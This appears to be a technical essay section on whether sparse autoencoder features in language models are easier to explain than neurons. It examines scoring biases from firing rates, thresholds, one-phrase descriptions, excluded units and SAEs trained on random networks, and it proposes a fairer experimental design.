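In the summer of 2023, an early experiment in the project that led to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues gave a result less favourable to learned features. It used top-and-random scoring on 40 to 150 units of each kind in Pythia-70M. The learned features scored higher than the neurons in an MLP layer, but in the residual stream at layer 2 their average score was no higher than that of the stream's individual dimensions.

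Single entries of the residual stream scored higher than random directions, and even higher than the neurons of the MLP layer. This was surprising, because there is little reason to expect a single entry to mean anything.

The researchers then scored the top fragments and the random fragments separately. The learned features beat every baseline on both sets. Their advantage disappeared only when the researchers combined the two sets in one correlation.

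This happened because some directions in the residual stream stay highly active across a whole fragment. The procedure chose top fragments by their average activation, which favours such directions. One group was active throughout text made up largely of numbers and had explanations like "numeric values, sequences, and lists". These explanations let the simulator tell the top fragments from the random ones, but not which tokens within a fragment had higher activations.

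Chen's division of the correlation into a part between fragments and a part within them shows how this produces a tie. Suppose that 64% of a dense direction's variance lies between fragments, along with 81% of the variance in the predictions. If the predicted fragment averages correlate at 0.9 with the true ones, and the predictions within fragments are worthless, the score is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.65 .$$

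A feature that fires on isolated words might have only 9% of its variance between fragments, and so might its predictions. With the same 0.9 between fragments and a respectable 0.6 within them, it scores

$$0.9 \times 0.09 + 0.6 \times 0.91 \approx 0.63 .$$

The dense direction scores slightly higher than the feature. On the top fragments alone, where its average is always high, its score would fall to about zero, while the feature's would stay at roughly 0.6.

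The combined score has some value, since knowing that a direction marks numerical text is informative. But anyone who wants to follow how the model processes a sentence token by token needs the within-fragment part of the score, and the learned features were clearly better on that part.

The published paper does not show the tie. Under top-and-random scoring, its SAE features score highest, and the residual stream's entries score no better than random directions. The team set the entries' negative activations to zero for that comparison, which may partly explain the difference.

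### What firing rates do to the comparison

In the random snippets that Bricken and colleagues used, the average neuron was active on 46% of tokens and the average feature on 12%.

Suppose a simulator recognises 90% of a unit's firings and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other tokens, whatever the unit. If activations and predictions are only 0 or 1, the scores are:

| Firing rate | Random text | Text on which half the tokens are firings |
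|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 0.01% | 0.09 | 0.89 |

With the same skill, the common unit scores ten times as high as the rare unit on random text, but all three units score the same on balanced text. Random text therefore favours neurons if the false-alarm rate is the same for both kinds of unit. With good explanations, the rate should be lower for rare features, because a correct explanation of a rare feature applies to very little text. But this precision would barely raise the score on the balanced test.

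When Bricken and colleagues reweighted their scores to match ordinary text, the neurons' scores fell much less than the features' did, which fits the table. The team suggests that neurons, being more polysemantic, are active often enough that random text can be used to test their explanations both when they fire and when they don't. A simpler reason is that the same false-alarm rate lowers a frequently active unit's score less, even if the unit responds to only one concept.

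Cunningham and colleagues also repeated their comparison on random fragments alone. The learned features still beat the baselines consistently, especially in the early layers. They think this probably understates the advantage, because the features are sparser than the baselines and activate less in any given fragment. The table supports them for truly random text. But they required every random fragment to contain some activity, which removes most of the possible false alarms for a rare feature and few of those for a dense direction. It isn't clear which of the two biases is larger.

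If rarity alone raised scores, the rarest features should score highest. Skew and kurtosis offer a rough check, because both are large when a unit is usually inactive and occasionally very active. For a unit that is either 0 or 1 and fires at a low rate $p$, skew is about $1/\sqrt{p}$ and kurtosis about $1/p$. Cunningham and colleagues found only a weak correlation between either measure and the top-and-random scores of their learned features. Their text gives 0.19 for skew and 0.24 for kurtosis, while their table gives 0.20 and 0.15. Even a correlation of 0.24 corresponds to less than 6% of the variance. However, noise in the scores weakens any such correlation, and a sample of only SAE features provides little evidence about units that fire as often as neurons.

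### Thresholds and sparser neurons

An SAE feature has a learned offset, almost always negative, which removes the kind of faint background activity that neurons can have. In an earlier example, an explanation predicted every firing but scored only 0.73 because of noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A threshold of 1.5 would remove the noise and raise the score to almost 1, even though the unit would still respond to the same concept.

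The 2023 experiment also tested whether the learned features score higher in the MLP layer because of their offset, which acts as a threshold. With the offset removed, the features still scored clearly higher than neurons and random directions. Giving neurons and random directions a negative offset of proportionate size raised their scores slightly at most. So the threshold does not account for most of the features' lead under top-and-random scoring. It mattered much more on random fragments, where removing the offset made the features' explanations almost useless for predicting variation.

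A threshold can also lower a top-and-random score. The random fragments that still activate the unit are more similar in subject to the top fragments, which makes the two groups harder for the simulator to tell apart.

Cunningham and colleagues ran a related control for the residual stream. For each token, they kept only the most active directions from principal and independent component analysis, matching the average number of active features in an SAE. The difference in sparsity explained at most a small fraction of the SAE features' lead. They did not apply this control to neurons, which is why Paulo and colleagues' sparser neurons are useful.

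Those neurons fire about as often, on average, as the SAE features. Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so with 32 active at a time the average neuron fires on about 0.2% of tokens. The 16,000-feature SAEs usually have about 35 features active per token, which also gives an average of about 0.2%. The features still score 0.11 higher on both tests. Reducing the number of active neurons from 256 to 32 raised their median scores by only 0.02 or 0.03 in Gemma and by 0.01 or less in Llama.

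The match holds only for the averages. Some neurons may be in the top 32 on a tenth of all tokens and others almost never, and the features' firing rates may be spread differently. The Gemma SAE also reads the residual stream instead of the neurons' own layer. But the SAE with random directions gives some further assurance that rarity alone does not produce the scores of trained SAEs. It had 131,072 directions, 50 of them active per token, so its features fired about as rarely on average as those of the large trained SAE, yet it scored 0.55 and 0.54, not far above chance.

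Sparsity may help neurons more if it is built into the model from the start. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only the most active neurons can fire. GPT-4o-mini explained 100 random neurons and classified ten active and ten silent examples for each. Its average accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model, compared with 0.667 for a dense model of the same width and 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss. Neurons can therefore reach scores typical of SAE features, at least on a balanced test. The experiment includes no SAE, so it can't show whether neurons or SAE features would score higher.

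A neuron that fires rarely can still respond to several concepts. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and individual neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training will therefore favor the polysemantic neuron.

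A neuron and a feature may sometimes differ mainly in the threshold. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features closely follow single neurons. For these features, the neuron's activation alone predicts when the feature fires with a median AUC of at least 0.977. At an AUC of 0.977, an average of 2.3% of the tokens on which the feature is silent still activate the neuron more strongly than a random token on which the feature fires. If the feature fires on one token in 1,000, there are about 23 such tokens for every one on which it fires. The feature could therefore score well while the neuron scores badly.

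The share of such features probably depends on the model and the method. In a replication published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda examined the directions of SAE features in another one-layer model. A single neuron accounted well for only 4% of the directions, and two to ten neurons accounted well for another 4%.

### One phrase per unit

Describing a unit with a single phrase lowers its score if the unit responds to several concepts. The neurons' low scores are therefore good evidence that neurons usually need longer descriptions than features do, but much weaker evidence that people can't describe neurons, because nobody tried longer descriptions for the neurons in these comparisons.

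An SAE is also described with more phrases in total. The main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. At one phrase per unit, that is eight times as many phrases for the same layer, so it would be reasonable to allow eight per neuron.

However, the number of phrases can't be the whole explanation, because Cunningham and colleagues found similar scores for dictionaries of different sizes, including some with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions. Small dictionaries reconstruct the activations less accurately, so their features may be easy to describe partly because these dictionaries leave out more of what the activations contain.

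Selecting the strongest examples favours neurons, because it hides the other concepts they respond to. Cunningham and colleagues describe an SAE feature that fires almost only on apostrophes and a residual-stream entry that also responds to them. Apostrophes make up a large share of the entry's strongest activations but a very small share of the middle and lower ones. The explanation "apostrophes" could therefore score well for both if only the strongest activations were used. The even sampling that Bricken and colleagues used removes much of the neurons' advantage. SAE features can have hidden concepts too, as Zhang and Wang argue, but the evidence for that is weaker.

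### The units and activity left out

Excluding rare features raises the SAE's average if those features have no good explanation. Bricken and colleagues left out 11% of their features, but the SAE would still have beaten the neurons if these had counted as failures. If Claude had guessed the output tokens for those features at random, its average over all features would have been about 71% instead of 74%, compared with 58% for the neurons.

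In the 131,000-feature dictionary of Paulo and colleagues, 30% of features fired fewer than 200 times in the sample. If none of these received a score and all counted as failures, the median of the whole dictionary would lie near the lower quartile of the scored features, which was 0.67 for fuzzing. That is still above the 0.62 for the top 32 neurons. SAE features would therefore keep an advantage over neurons despite exclusions of this size, though a smaller one than the reported scores suggest.

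Selection can also raise the average score in less obvious ways. In the 2023 residual-stream experiment, features that also appeared in almost identical form in a second dictionary scored higher than the rest. A researcher who reports only those features, perhaps because they seem more trustworthy, will get a higher average.

The feature scores leave out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer provides. Cunningham and colleagues found that the same kind of replacement in layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 25 to 40. The neurons account for everything their layer does, including whatever is hardest to describe, while the features account only for the part that a sparse dictionary could capture.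 That part is quite possibly also the easiest to put into words.

### SAEs on random networks

Several experiments test whether SAE features would score well even if the network had learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their model and trained an SAE on the result. The annotator preferred the trained model's features, but the median automated score was higher for the shuffled model. Many of the shuffled model's features fire on one particular token regardless of context, which makes them trivial to explain. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about as badly as neurons.

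In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended this to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal model, on copies with random weights, and on a control that received new random noise in place of each token's usual vector. Every SAE had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions and kept 32 active per token, so the average firing rate was the same for all versions of a model.

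For the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. The control's features were as sparse as the others, but their activity had no consistent relation to the text, so sparsity didn't raise their scores. A network with random weights still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, which is enough for an SAE to find features for individual words.

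Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's strongest activity spreads over different tokens, and the results support this explanation. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not grow in this way. The fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and compared SAEs that each averaged 160 active features out of 73,728. GPT-4o-mini explained 200 random features from each SAE. For each feature, it then classified 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random passages that did not. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average. A partly random one scored 0.87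 according to the abstract and 0.88 according to the results section.

In the partly random SAE, each direction used for reconstruction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This still allows considerable learning, because a vector can meet that limit and also reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far larger than chance would produce.

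More importantly for the scores, an SAE has separate weights that determine when each feature fires, and in this version they were trained. An explanation only has to predict when the feature fires. When Korznikov and colleagues instead froze those weights at random values and trained only the thresholds and the reconstruction, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. This is a better test of whether learning affects the score, and it suggests that the effect is large.

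The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is also hard to interpret because the test was balanced. An explanation with 80% recall and no false alarms scores 0.90, and the same recall with 6% false alarms scores 0.87. If the feature fires in one passage in 500, precision is 100% for the first and about 3% for the second. The two SAEs could therefore differ greatly despite the small gap, or not at all, since the comparison was run only once.

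These experiments make high explanation scores weaker evidence that an SAE has found the units the model computes with. Neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues conclude that SAEs learn nothing meaningful. Neither team scored any neurons, so their results also don't show that neurons are as easy to describe as SAE features. Part of the SAEs' lead over neurons may come from features for single words, which an SAE would also find in a random network. But a unit that fires on one word is still easier to describe than one that fires on citations, dialogue and Korean text, whether or not the model learned anything interesting to produce it.

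### A fairer comparison

A better experiment would take neurons and SAE features from the same MLP layer and compare them at the same firing rate. Few neurons naturally fire on one token in 1,000, and those that do may be unusual, so it would be better to sample neurons at random and give each one a threshold that it exceeds on one token in 1,000. The features would either fire at about that rate already or be more common ones with a raised threshold. A third group, of random directions with thresholds set the same way, would show how much of any score comes from the threshold. Repeating all three groups in a copy of the model with random weights would show how much comes from the text.

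A threshold discards activity that may affect the model's output. The researchers should therefore also measure how much worse the model predicts text when it runs with only the activity above the thresholds, and when it runs with the SAE's reconstruction. A score of 0.9 is not impressive if the threshold removes most of the neuron's effect on the model, or if the SAE reconstructs the layer badly.

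Every neuron and SAE feature should get the same number of activating examples, drawn from the same number of documents and from across its range of activation. Using 40 examples for the explainer and 100 others for scoring would match what Paulo and colleagues used. Each neuron and feature should then be scored twice, first with one phrase and then with up to eight that jointly predict its activity. If neurons score as well as features when eight phrases are allowed, they scored lower with one because they respond to more concepts; otherwise, something else makes them hard to describe.

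The scoring set also needs enough random text to reveal false alarms, weighted to restore the natural rate of one firing in 1,000 tokens. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 25,000 random tokens would keep the resulting error near 10%. At the price Paulo and colleagues give for simulation with Llama 70B, this would cost roughly 32 cents per unit for one-phrase explanations, including the activating passages. Six groups of 300 units would cost less than $600. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.3, groups of this size are enough to detect an average gap of about 0.05. Units that fire on one token in 10,000 would need about ten times as much random text.

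A single random draw of text can shift every score at once. Researchers should therefore score all groups on the same text, so that much of the shift cancels out in the differences between groups, and repeat the whole comparison on several draws.

The researchers should choose the sample of units before they know which ones will produce a score. A unit counts as a failure if it fires too rarely to supply the examples, if the explainer finds no pattern, or if the simulator predicts the same value everywhere. For each group, the report should give the number of failures of each kind and the average score with and without the failed units.
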